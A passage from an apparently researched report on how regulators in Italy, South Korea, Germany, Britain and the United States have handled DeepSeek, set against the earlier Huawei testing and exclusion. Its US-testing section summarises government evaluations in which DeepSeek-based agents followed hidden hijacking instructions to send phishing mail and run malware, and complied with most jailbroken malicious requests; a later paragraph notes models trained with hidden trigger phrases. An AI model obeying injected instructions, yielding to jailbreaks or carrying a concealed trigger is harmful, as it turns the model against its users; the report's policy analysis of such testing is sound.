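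If regulators keep a Chinese chatbot out, Europeans may become more dependent on American ones. American companies therefore have a commercial interest in the findings against DeepSeek, though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

The Korean case shows that a regulator can get results from a Chinese AI developer even if the company has no local office to search and keeps the same owner. South Korea was also among the governments that barred DeepSeek from official devices, but its privacy commission acted separately from those bans and let the public use the app again once DeepSeek had made changes.

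### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, had a better argument than the Garante for applying the GDPR. She noted in a press release that the German app stores described the app in German and that people could use it in German (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). On 6 May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to withdraw the app from the German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for those transfers, but it did none of these.

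On 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, in coordination with the data protection authorities of Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen. Heise's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* notes that fines are the normal penalty for breaking the GDPR and that a block would be new. A fine would have been hard to collect from a company with no German office, whereas Apple and Google both do a lot of business in Germany.

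Kamp used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. The article requires platforms to let anyone report content that they think is illegal. The platform must consider the report promptly and fairly, but the report does not oblige it to remove anything. A report can still put pressure on the platform because a platform is generally not liable for illegal content it hosts until it knows about that content, and a report can give it that knowledge.

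A notice has this effect only if a careful platform could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Kamp's case depended on whether data in China receives protection equivalent to that in the EU. The Irish regulator had spent more than three years on a similar question about TikTok, so Apple and Google could reasonably say that they could not settle it in a few weeks. Google also sells a rival chatbot, Gemini, so Kamp was asking it to judge a competitor.

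The law professor Théodore Christakis objected to the notice on two grounds, summarised in Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*. He argued first that DeepSeek may not be making a "transfer" at all. European regulators' guidelines use that term for one organisation passing data to another, and a user in Berlin who types into DeepSeek gives the data directly to the Chinese company. TikTok's case was different because its Irish company gave other companies in China access to the data. Other parts of the GDPR, such as the security duty the Garante relied on, might still cover what DeepSeek does.

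Kamp could answer that DeepSeek passes users' data to Chinese data processors, separate companies that handle it on DeepSeek's behalf, as her press release alleges. Under the same guidelines, that can be a transfer even if both companies are in China. Evidence like the Korean finding about Volcano Engine would support this argument. But the press release named no processor and relied mainly on Chinese law and the location of the servers.

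Christakis's second objection was that a non-binding notice makes private companies the judges of a privacy dispute. An app could then be illegal in one country and acceptable in the next without any court having reviewed it. He would have preferred an order under Article 9 of the same act, as a last resort against companies that have no EU office and refuse to cooperate. A public body would make that decision, which would bind the platform and which a court could review. But Article 9 sets conditions for such orders without giving regulators the power to issue them, so the Berlin regulator would have needed that power from another law.

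Neither store appears to have removed the app, which was still available in August 2025 according to Pulse-Z, a website that invites contributions from its readers. Pulse-Z quotes Google as saying, "We don't intend to remove the app", but does not say when or to whom, so the refusal is less certain than the notice itself. It also reports that Apple had not answered the Berlin authority. If the report is right, Berlin achieved less than Italy, where DeepSeek withdrew the app.

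### The limit set by open weights

All of these measures concern a service that DeepSeek runs. The Garante's order covers data that the two companies process, and the Korean changes and the Berlin notice concern the app. But DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, so anyone in Milan, Seoul or Berlin can run a model on their own computer or use a copy hosted by an American or European company. None of the three regulators restricted either use.

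Running the model outside China can improve privacy. If it runs on a computer in Milan, the user's questions need not go to China, and a company that hosts it in Europe has to comply with the GDPR itself. This is much less reassuring for safety, because a copy of the model can do the same harmful things wherever it runs. Whoever runs it can remove DeepSeek's safeguards, and DeepSeek cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, even if a regulator orders it to.

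The rules on training data are the part of privacy law that comes closest to restricting the model weights themselves. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board advised that if a developer unlawfully trained a model on personal data, it could also be unlawful for others to use the model, unless the model is anonymous. This could in principle apply to a European company running DeepSeek's weights. The Garante asked DeepSeek about its training data but made no finding on the subject in its order. In its ChatGPT decision, it found that OpenAI had lacked a legal basis for training, but the court in Rome annulled that decision without ruling on the point.

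The regulators also did not examine what the model could be used for. The Garante asked about personal data, not about whether DeepSeek's model could help someone break into a computer system or make a weapon, how easily users could get around its safeguards, or what safety tests DeepSeek had run before release. The Korean commission inspected where the app sent data, which takes technical skill, but not the same skill as testing a model for dangerous capabilities. France's data protection authority said in January 2025 that its AI department was analysing DeepSeek, but it too was looking for data protection risks.

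Open weights would have made such a test easier in one respect, because a regulator can download the model and test it on its own. To find out what happens to data on a server in China, it needs DeepSeek's help.

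## Italian consumer law and chatbots that give false answers

While privacy regulators questioned DeepSeek's handling of personal data, Italy's competition and consumer authority, AGCM, accused the company of failing to warn users about hallucinations, the false or invented content that a language model presents as fact. AGCM opened the case on 2 April 2025 but received no confirmation that its notice had reached DeepSeek in China, so it published the notice on 16 June in its *Bollettino N. 23 del 16 giugno 2025* (2025). DeepSeek had rebuffed Italy's privacy regulator in January, but by September it had hired lawyers in Milan and was negotiating with AGCM.

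### How a missing warning becomes an unfair practice

Articles 20 to 22 of Italy's Consumer Code forbid commercial practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to distort consumers' economic behaviour. ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that they cover leaving out important information as well as giving false information. AGCM accused DeepSeek only of failing to warn users that its chatbot could give false answers, not of claiming that it was always right.

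DeepSeek's chatbot is free, so it is not obvious that users make an economic choice the company could distort. AGCM reasoned that choosing DeepSeek over a competitor's chatbot is a "commercial decision" under the code. It cited Italian court rulings that consumer law can cover free services because companies may use them to attract customers. The Indiana Court of Appeals also brought the free TikTok app under consumer law, but it did so by treating users' data as the price.

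AGCM argued that users who see no proper warning choose DeepSeek wrongly believing that they can fully rely on its answers. They may then rely on those answers when making decisions about their health, money or legal problems. AGCM did not name anyone who had been misled.

DeepSeek showed a warning, "AI-generated, for reference only", but only in English, even to people chatting in Italian. It also disclosed in its terms of use that answers "may contain errors or omissions", but users had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage and click a link to read the terms. AGCM considered the warning too vague for an average consumer and the terms too hard to find.

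The French developer Mistral faced the same charge two months later and replied that everyone knows AI systems can hallucinate. If the average consumer knows this, leaving out the warning misleads hardly anyone. AGCM never ruled on that argument, because it closed the cases without deciding whether the companies had broken the law.

### What DeepSeek promised

On 16 December 2025 AGCM closed the case by accepting commitments from DeepSeek, as the Consumer Code allows. The company promised:

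- a permanent banner under the chat box telling users always to check the answers, which may contain inaccuracies. It appears in Italian when the user writes in Italian, and the registration page carries the same warning;
- a further warning inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance;
- terms of use in Italian for visitors with Italian internet addresses, linked from the banner and the registration page;
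- work on its models to reduce hallucinations.

The last promise goes beyond labelling. DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025) describes work at three stages. Before training, the company filters unreliable material from the data. It then refines the model with questions and answers designed to correct hallucinations, and with a reward model, a separate program that scores the chatbot's answers and penalises invented ones. Once the chatbot is in use, it can search the web and give priority to authoritative sources. DeepSeek also promised workshops on Italian consumer law for its staff.

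AGCM praised the technical work as an experiment in self-correction for AI models. But DeepSeek described much of it in the past tense, saying it had already built the questions and answers, adjusted the reward model and added web search, so it is hard to tell which of these steps it took because of the case.

The case shows that a developer may offer to improve a model as part of a settlement, and that the authority can then make the offer binding. It does not establish that consumer law can force a developer to retrain a model, because AGCM said that the warnings and translations would have been enough to answer its charge.

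### Deadlines and compliance

DeepSeek had to carry out the measures within 90 days of the decision and report to AGCM within 120 days of receiving it. The commitments have no end date. If DeepSeek breaks them, AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, though, as in Germany, a fine might be hard to collect. For repeated breaches, AGCM can suspend the company's business for up to 30 days. AGCM can also reopen the case if DeepSeek gave it incomplete or misleading information.

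A South China Morning Post reporter found a longer warning on the Italian version of DeepSeek's website in January 2026, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe*. On 30 April, AGCM confirmed in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) that permanent warnings were in place. DeepSeek's compliance report was due at about that time, but in the announcement AGCM neither mentioned one nor said whether the chatbot now made fewer errors.

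### The cases against Mistral and Nova AI

AGCM brought the same charge against Mistral over its chatbot, Le Chat, and against Scaleup, the Turkish company behind Nova AI, an app that gives access to other companies' chatbots. It closed both cases without a fine. AGCM (2026) sets out Mistral's commitments, and PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) describes Nova's.

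| Service | Country | Case opened | Commitments accepted | Main promise beyond warnings and Italian terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 2 April 2025 | 16 December 2025 | Reduce hallucinations |
| Le Chat | France | 3 June 2025 | 17 February 2026 | Translate the whole website into Italian |
| Nova AI | Turkey | 30 May 2025 | 21 April 2026 | Explain that it only gives access to other companies' chatbots |

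Mistral argued that Italian consumer law had not applied to it until 29 May 2025, when it began promoting Le Chat in Italy with the telecoms company Iliad. AGCM opened its case five days later. By the time of the decision, Mistral had made all the changes it promised except translating its website.

The French case is good evidence that AGCM did not pursue DeepSeek simply because it was Chinese. AGCM made the same charge against a company from another EU country, using much the same reasoning, and a contest with China would give Italy no reason to do that. Its case against DeepSeek did not depend on Chinese law or on who owned the company. ECC-Net Italia reported that AGCM had objected to the chatbot's refusal to discuss the 1989 events in Tiananmen Square. But AGCM defined hallucinations as inaccurate, misleading or invented content, which would not normally include a refusal to answer.

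Only DeepSeek promised to reduce its model's errors. AGCM may have treated the Chinese company more strictly, or DeepSeek may have offered more because it wanted to settle. The decisions do not show whether AGCM asked for the technical work.

The three cases also don't show how AGCM would treat the largest American chatbots. It appears not to have brought a hallucination case against OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, possibly because their chatbots already had warnings. *Delibera 80/26/CONS*, from Italy's communications authority AGCOM, cites AGCM's view that the platforms behind Nova, including GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, already warned users that answers could be wrong. If so, not pursuing the companies would be consistent with the rule AGCM applied to DeepSeek. But AGCM has not published a comparison of their warnings with the permanent Italian banner it accepted from DeepSeek, so outsiders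 cannot tell whether it held them to the same standard.

AGCM has pursued American companies over other aspects of their AI products:

- In July 2025 it opened a competition case over Meta's AI assistant in WhatsApp, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*.
- In 2026 it investigated how Microsoft had announced a price rise after adding its Copilot assistant to Microsoft 365, as Multiplayer.it's *Stangata Microsoft 365 per Copilot* reported.
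- In October it opened a case against the music generator Suno over unfair contract terms, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust*.

In November 2026, AGCM opened another case involving hallucination warnings, against Use AI, which sells access to GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek through one subscription. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported that the case also concerns trial offers, renewals and the right to cancel. As in the Nova case, the company resells access to the American models and does not develop them.

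### The dispute with the communications authority

Because DeepSeek offers its service online, AGCM had to ask AGCOM, Italy's communications authority, for an opinion. AGCOM refused to give one and claimed jurisdiction over the matter. In Italy, AGCOM enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU law under which Berlin sent its notice to Apple and Google.

AGCOM's *Delibera N. 273/25/CONS* (2025) points to the search button in DeepSeek's chat window and argues that a chatbot acts as a search engine when it searches the web and combines the results into one answer. The preamble to the EU's AI Act gives this kind of chatbot as an example of AI used as a search engine.

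AGCM compared DeepSeek with Google by giving both the same greeting, "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?"). Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and offered to help. AGCM concluded that DeepSeek searches only if the user turns the function on and the question calls for a search, and otherwise answers from what it learned in training. AGCM added that the Digital Services Act covers only intermediary services, such as hosting other people's content, and that AGCOM had not shown DeepSeek to be one.

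AGCM's argument about search will weaken as more chatbots search routinely. In the Mistral case, AGCM already had to rely partly on users being able to turn search off. Its other argument is stronger, because the Digital Services Act expressly preserves consumer law. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2018 that consumer law gives way only to more specific rules that are incompatible with it.

The resolution in AGCM's favour that PPC Land describes is only AGCM's own conclusion. AGCOM kept open the possibility of a separate case and asked for a new agreement on how the two authorities divide their work. DeepSeek could therefore satisfy AGCM and still face questions from AGCOM about the same chat window.

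The Digital Services Act requires search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create and undergo independent audits. AGCOM's classification could therefore subject a chatbot of that size to much closer checks than AGCM's warnings do.

### No error rate, before or after

AGCM expects DeepSeek to reduce the average number of hallucinations its models produce, but neither the decision nor the commitments record how many the models produced before. At the start of the case, AGCM asked DeepSeek about its Italian services, users, promotion and corporate structure, but not about how often the chatbot was wrong or what tests the company had run.

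The commitments set no target and require no public test. PPC Land notes that DeepSeek must report which measures it has taken but does not have to show that errors have fallen. Fang Liang of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told the South China Morning Post that the changes to the website were fairly easy but "the technical improvements are harder to guarantee".

AGCM could have run a simple check by asking the chatbot the same Italian medical and legal questions before and after the changes. Setting a binding target would be harder, because the error rate depends on the questions, and a company could lower it by making the chatbot refuse more of them. But even a rough comparison would have given AGCM some evidence of whether the promised work had made a difference.

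Another weakness of the promise about web search is that search can correct a false answer only when the chatbot uses it, and AGCM had stressed in its argument with AGCOM that DeepSeek often doesn't.

Like the privacy orders, the warnings cover only DeepSeek's own service, although better training would also improve copies of the model hosted elsewhere. Outsiders can download and compare older and newer models, but they could not tell how much of any improvement was due to the Italian case.

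### Whether warnings change what users do

AGCM judged the banner effective because of its wording, language, colours, font and link to the terms. It cited no test of whether people notice the banner or check more answers after reading it.

Some experimental evidence suggests that warnings can help. Mahjabin Nahar and colleagues, in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), showed 419 people both accurate and hallucinated answers, with or without a warning about possible inaccuracies. The warning made people better at detecting hallucinations and did not significantly reduce their trust in the accurate answers. This supports AGCM's approach, but the participants had been asked to judge accuracy, which people using a chatbot for something else may not think to do.

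How a system words its doubt also matters. In *I'm Not Sure, But...* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately, though they still relied on some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

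DeepSeek's banner is impersonal and appears whether an answer is right or wrong, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check. The extra warning on medical, legal and financial questions is better targeted, but it depends on the subject, not on how likely the answer is to be false. Neither experiment followed people who had seen the same warning every day for months, and such people may well stop noticing it.

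## Huawei, DeepSeek and the choice between testing and exclusion

AGCM closed its case against DeepSeek without measuring how often the chatbot was wrong. In Britain, by contrast, specialists examined Huawei's software for a decade before ministers excluded the company from 5G networks. The United States excluded Huawei without a comparable testing programme. In DeepSeek's case, one federal department tests the company's models and another has ordered civilian agencies to remove them.

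Privacy and consumer law played almost no part in the action against Huawei. Governments restricted the company mainly through telecoms, procurement and export law, and American prosecutors charged it over sanctions on Iran and the theft of trade secrets. No privacy regulator or state attorney general is known to have brought a major case against it. The closest example was a private class action by American buyers over early battery failure in the Nexus 6P, a phone Huawei made for Google. The two companies settled for $9.75 million in 2019.

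This is probably partly because Huawei's most sensitive customers were telecoms operators. An attorney general who sues over a home router can point to the word "secure" on the box. But an operator buying thousands of base stations negotiates its own contract and employs engineers, so laws that protect easily misled shoppers are a poor fit.

### Britain's evaluation centre

BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, chose Huawei as a supplier in 2005. In 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held high-level British security clearances. They could test the equipment British operators used and read its source code, the instructions programmers write and a computer converts into working software.

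In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government kept the centre inside the company, largely because that gave the staff better access to the code, but set up an oversight board in 2014. A senior official of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was his deputy. Other government departments and the telecoms operators also had seats. GCHQ took the lead in choosing the centre's senior staff, and each year the accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

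Temu and TikTok also pay the firms that check them. But the British examiners answered to a board chaired by a government official, and the board published its conclusions every year, even when they embarrassed Huawei.

### What the examiners found

In its first three annual reports, the board concluded that the arrangement had dealt sufficiently with the risks to national security. In 2018 it said that it could offer only "limited assurance", and it repeated that judgement in 2019, 2020 and 2021.

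The 2019 report explains why in the most detail. In the software for one 4G base station, the examiners found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and hundreds of partial copies of other versions. Some were old enough to have publicly known flaws. A developer that keeps one copy of a library can fix a flaw once, but Huawei would have had to find every copy. The examiners also found hundreds of calls to functions that copy data without checking whether it fits in the space available, a classic weakness that attackers use to take control of a program. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion on improving its engineering, but the board saw little reason yet to be confident that this would work.

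The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that protects civilian networks, thought the defects came from bad engineering rather than Chinese state interference, and that any capable attacker could exploit them. In 2019 the examiners found a flaw in Huawei's broadband equipment serious enough that operators had to take extraordinary measures to contain it.

The examiners could also spend months on source code without knowing for certain that it matched the software running in Britain. Operators install binaries, the machine-readable files that a computer builds from the source code. If engineers can repeat the build and get an identical file, they know that the code they read is the code in the network, but Huawei's builds were not reliably repeatable. Later reports recorded slow progress on this, product by product.

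Even with perfect builds, the centre could have given only limited assurance. Searching millions of lines of code can find defects but cannot prove that none remain, and an update may add new ones. The centre had better access to Huawei than any regulator has had to DeepSeek, and more of the expertise needed to use that access. But it could not make Huawei fix its code, and until 2021 the government had no clear statutory power to make an operator remove a supplier's equipment.

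### Why Britain ordered removal

In January 2020, after years of these findings, the British government decided to keep Huawei. It barred the company from the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and capped its share of the rest at 35%. The NCSC thought it could manage the remaining risk. Many Conservative MPs disagreed, and in March they came within 24 votes of defeating the government over the decision.

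On 15 May the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules on Huawei, which it had put on its Entity List a year earlier to restrict sales of American technology to the company. Foreign factories now needed a licence to make chips to Huawei's designs with American equipment or software. Nearly every advanced chip factory depended on such tools, so Huawei would have to redesign its products around other components.

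The NCSC reviewed its advice and concluded that it could no longer expect to manage the risk of future Huawei equipment. The redesign would probably cause new faults, and much of what the examiners had learned about the old products would not apply to the new ones. On 14 July Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told operators to buy no Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove all of it from their networks by the end of 2027. He estimated that the government's restrictions would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

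The sanctions were thus the official reason for the change, and the timing makes it hard to believe that Britain would have acted in July 2020 without them. They explain the ban on new purchases better than the removal of installed equipment, which contained the older chips, although its spare parts and upgrades would have come from the new supply chain. President Trump claimed credit for the change on the day it was announced, and pressure from Washington and from the government's own MPs probably explains part of what the sanctions do not.

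This outcome differed from a failed inspection because Huawei could in principle have corrected its OpenSSL copies and its builds, but it had no power to change an American export rule.

The UK kept some of its testing expertise after the decision. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 placed security duties on all operators, whichever suppliers they use, and let the communications regulator Ofcom inspect them and fine them up to 10% of turnover. In 2022 the NCSC published a method for assessing any supplier's engineering. The government also funded a telecoms laboratory in the West Midlands, run by the National Physical Laboratory, to test equipment from different manufacturers. The evaluation centre has had less and less to examine, and the board's 2021 report appears to be the last it published.

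### America excluded Huawei without a testing centre

The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE threatened American networks. Small rural carriers went on buying from them because the equipment was cheap and it worked. Congress barred federal agencies from buying it in 2018, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, then took three main steps:

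- In November 2019 it stopped carriers from spending money from the Universal Service Fund, a subsidy of about $8.5 billion a year, on equipment from any company it designated a security threat. It designated Huawei and ZTE in June 2020.
- It ran a programme, ordered by Congress, that pays small carriers to replace the equipment. Congress first provided $1.9 billion and raised the limit to nearly $5 billion in December 2024.
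- In November 2022 it stopped authorising new Huawei and ZTE models for sale in the United States.

The FCC designates a company based on all the evidence taken together, and it did not have to find that Huawei had spied on anyone. It relied on the company's links to the Chinese state and military, the National Intelligence Law, and the conclusions of Congress and other agencies. It also cited reports of security flaws, including the British oversight board's. The board's findings came from a centre that Huawei had paid for, and they were the most detailed technical evidence available to the FCC.

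Huawei challenged the funding rule, and in June 2021 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld it in *Huawei Technologies USA v. FCC*. Huawei's most serious argument was that a telecoms regulator had no authority to make judgements about national security. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan wrote that this argument gave the court "pause", and that the court would set the rule aside if the FCC were conducting foreign policy. But he found that the agency was protecting the networks it subsidises, within its broad statutory authority and with advice from the security agencies. The court also held that the FCC had considered the evidence reasonably and that companies were not entitled to a trial-style hearing before a designation. It did not rule on Huawei's initial designation because it considered review premature.

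The judges decided only whether the FCC had acted lawfully and reasonably, not whether Huawei's equipment was unsafe. In 2024, another appeals court upheld the FCC's restrictions on cameras from Hikvision and Dahua. But it found that the FCC had defined "critical infrastructure", where it would not allow the cameras, too broadly, and told it to narrow the definition.

### Federal tests of DeepSeek

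Since 2025 the United States has had a body for AI that is closer to the British centre. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a comparison of three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks.

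CAISI tested resistance to two kinds of attack. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. In jailbreaking, a user words a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. With one common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

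Both results concern conduct that a developer can change, and neither depends on Chinese law or on who owns the company. A state attorney general could use them as evidence in an ordinary deception case if DeepSeek had advertised its models as secure.

Other findings are weaker evidence about safety. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones, but the rates were modest. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, puts DeepSeek's at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for the American models. The rates also vary widely by language. In CAISI's later, expanded test of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in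 Spanish or Arabic.

The evaluation's political setting has damaged its credibility more than its method has. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI had to study leading Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" that showed "American AI dominates". The comparison included no company from a third country, so it could not show whether DeepSeek's weaknesses were typical of cheaper models in general. The American developer Eric Hartford also objected that CAISI had found no backdoor or malicious code, and that warnings about data going to China do not apply to people who run the model on their own computers. His second point is right about privacy, but running the model locally does not remove the danger of an agent that obeys a stranger's instructions.

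### The 2026 edition

CAISI published its latest DeepSeek evaluation in May 2026, covering the V4 Pro model. It ran the weights on rented cloud processors, without using DeepSeek's service, and checked its set-up by reproducing one of the company's own results. It had also committed to a list of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not drop those on which DeepSeek did well.

CAISI (2026) combined the results using a method from school testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore has an even chance of solving it. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the scores, giving equal weight to five subjects. It then converted them to a scale on which gaining 200 points about triples a model's odds of solving a task.

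V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older, although by DeepSeek's own figures V4 Pro matched models that were only two months old.

The eight-month figure combines results that vary widely by subject. V4 Pro almost matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but it solved only 44% of CAISI's software-porting tasks, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5, and an estimated 32% of CAISI's hacking challenges, compared with 71%. The porting test is not public, which keeps developers from training on the answers but also means DeepSeek cannot rerun it to dispute the score.

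One result favoured DeepSeek. In 2026 CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 it had found that an American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini, did the same work for 35% less on average. The 2026 result is some of the best evidence that CAISI reports what it measures, whatever its minister says about it, because an office that existed only to run down Chinese products would be unlikely to publish it.

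However, the 2026 edition is less useful than the first for judging safety, because it contains no results on hijacking, jailbreaking or censorship. It measures how well V4 Pro can attack a computer system, but not how easily an attacker can turn the model against its user. It therefore doesn't show whether DeepSeek has corrected the weaknesses of 2025 or made them worse.

CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It found the model potentially more robust against both kinds of attack than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, though GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. If one Chinese developer can do better, DeepSeek's results reflect its own engineering choices more than its nationality.

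Britain now tests Chinese models too. In July 2026 its AI Security Institute, with CAISI, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a newer Moonshot model. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The American models were not named, which makes the comparison harder to check. Britain's involvement still makes the result harder to dismiss as American trade propaganda, although Britain is a close US ally and has itself excluded a Chinese supplier.

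### What testing open weights can settle

Open weights solve the problem that Huawei's builds caused in Banbury. An agency can test a file, record its digital fingerprint and use that to confirm that it installs the same file. DeepSeek cannot change that copy from China. The company's app offers no such assurance, because nobody outside the company can tell which model its servers are running on a given day.

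Language models are also harder to examine than Huawei's code was. An engineer who reads source code can see that a function copies data unsafely. No one can read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights in this way, so testers mostly have to infer its behaviour from trials. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it received a particular phrase, and a tester who never typed the phrase would be unlikely to notice. In a joint November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee warn that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The limits of testing are a reason for caution with important systems, but they apply to any developer's model and are not evidence that DeepSeek has hidden anything.

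CAISI also notes that anyone who runs the weights can get around the safeguards. Making the model harder to jailbreak would therefore protect ordinary users but would not stop a determined criminal.

### The removal order of October 2026

On 24 July 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made the order public in October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) gives the fullest account. The order does not cover national security systems, but a December 2025 law had already restricted DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

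DHS gave several grounds:

- DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the government has "extensive authority" to access private companies' infrastructure.
- The service collects personal information when people open an account and may track them. What federal staff or contractors type into it could reach China and produce useful intelligence.
- Security researchers had found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.
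- The models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

The first three concern the service and the app, and overlap with earlier allegations by privacy regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany. Only the last clearly applies to weights on an American server, and DHS offers the least evidence for it. According to Bot Mutiny, the order's footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, an analysis of the iPhone app by the security firm NowSecure, and a report by a House select committee. The committee report is probably *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), from the House Select Committee on the CCP. It accuses the app of siphoning data to China and DeepSeek of building its model with stolen American technology. Bot Mutiny does not mention CAISI's hijacking results among the sources, although they would support the claim about vulnerabilities far better than a study of a phone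 app.

The DHS order leaves out one trade grievance. In September three American security agencies had accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. That accusation would have been a weak ground for a security order, since copying a competitor does not make a product unsafe for its users.

### Products built on the models

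The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Open Magazine's *Why the US Wants DeepSeek Off Government Systems* reports that the definition includes model weights. An American company that sells an agency a document-search tool running on DeepSeek's weights in Virginia therefore has to replace the model, even if no data leaves the state. A standard contract clause, *52.204-30*, extends such orders to civilian contractors. They may not provide or use a prohibited product from any supplier in performing a federal contract.

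The models may be harder to trace than a radio mast, which carries its maker's name, because a software company can adapt a free model and sell the result under its own brand. The two House committees found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. According to *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the order covers 102 agencies, but there is no public evidence that federal agencies were running DeepSeek before it. The order may mainly affect what contractors build next.

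### How DHS reached the decision

DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. An interagency council reviews a supplier and recommends exclusion, and DHS decides for civilian agencies. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the council may use non-public information and that the rules offer limited recourse once an order is out. The act does let a supplier petition a federal appeals court. The council may have seen stronger evidence than the order cites, but outsiders cannot credit DHS with evidence they have not seen.

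Agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to ask for an exception, and CISA decides on the requests. If the period began on 24 July, it ended around 22 September, four weeks before the public learned of the order. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice does not say how to count the 60 days.

China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded on the day of publication by accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising trade and technology. She said that China would protect its companies' legitimate interests but did not address the flaws in the app. She had little need to, because DHS had put so much weight on the location of the servers and the reach of Chinese law.

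TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* draws a comparison with Microsoft's Copilot that suggests how an exclusion can be revised on new evidence. The House of Representatives banned Copilot from its systems in April 2024 because congressional data might reach unapproved cloud services. In September 2025 it announced that it would introduce Copilot after all, with additional legal and data protections. DeepSeek could fix its iPhone app, but it can't change the country its owners live in, and the published grounds for excluding it don't suggest any test that its model weights could pass.

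The chairmen of the two House committees behind the November report think the United States "has seen this movie before" with Huawei, and fear another removal that takes years and costs billions. Their comparison is strongest on price, since American companies choose Chinese models for their low price, much as rural carriers chose Huawei equipment. It is weaker on the cost of removal, because replacing the model behind a piece of software usually doesn't require replacing equipment on cell towers. The government can also keep examining a model after banning it. Open Magazine reports that the DHS order allows exceptions for specified research and testing, so CAISI could legally test the next version of DeepSeek.

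## The same statutes used against American AI developers

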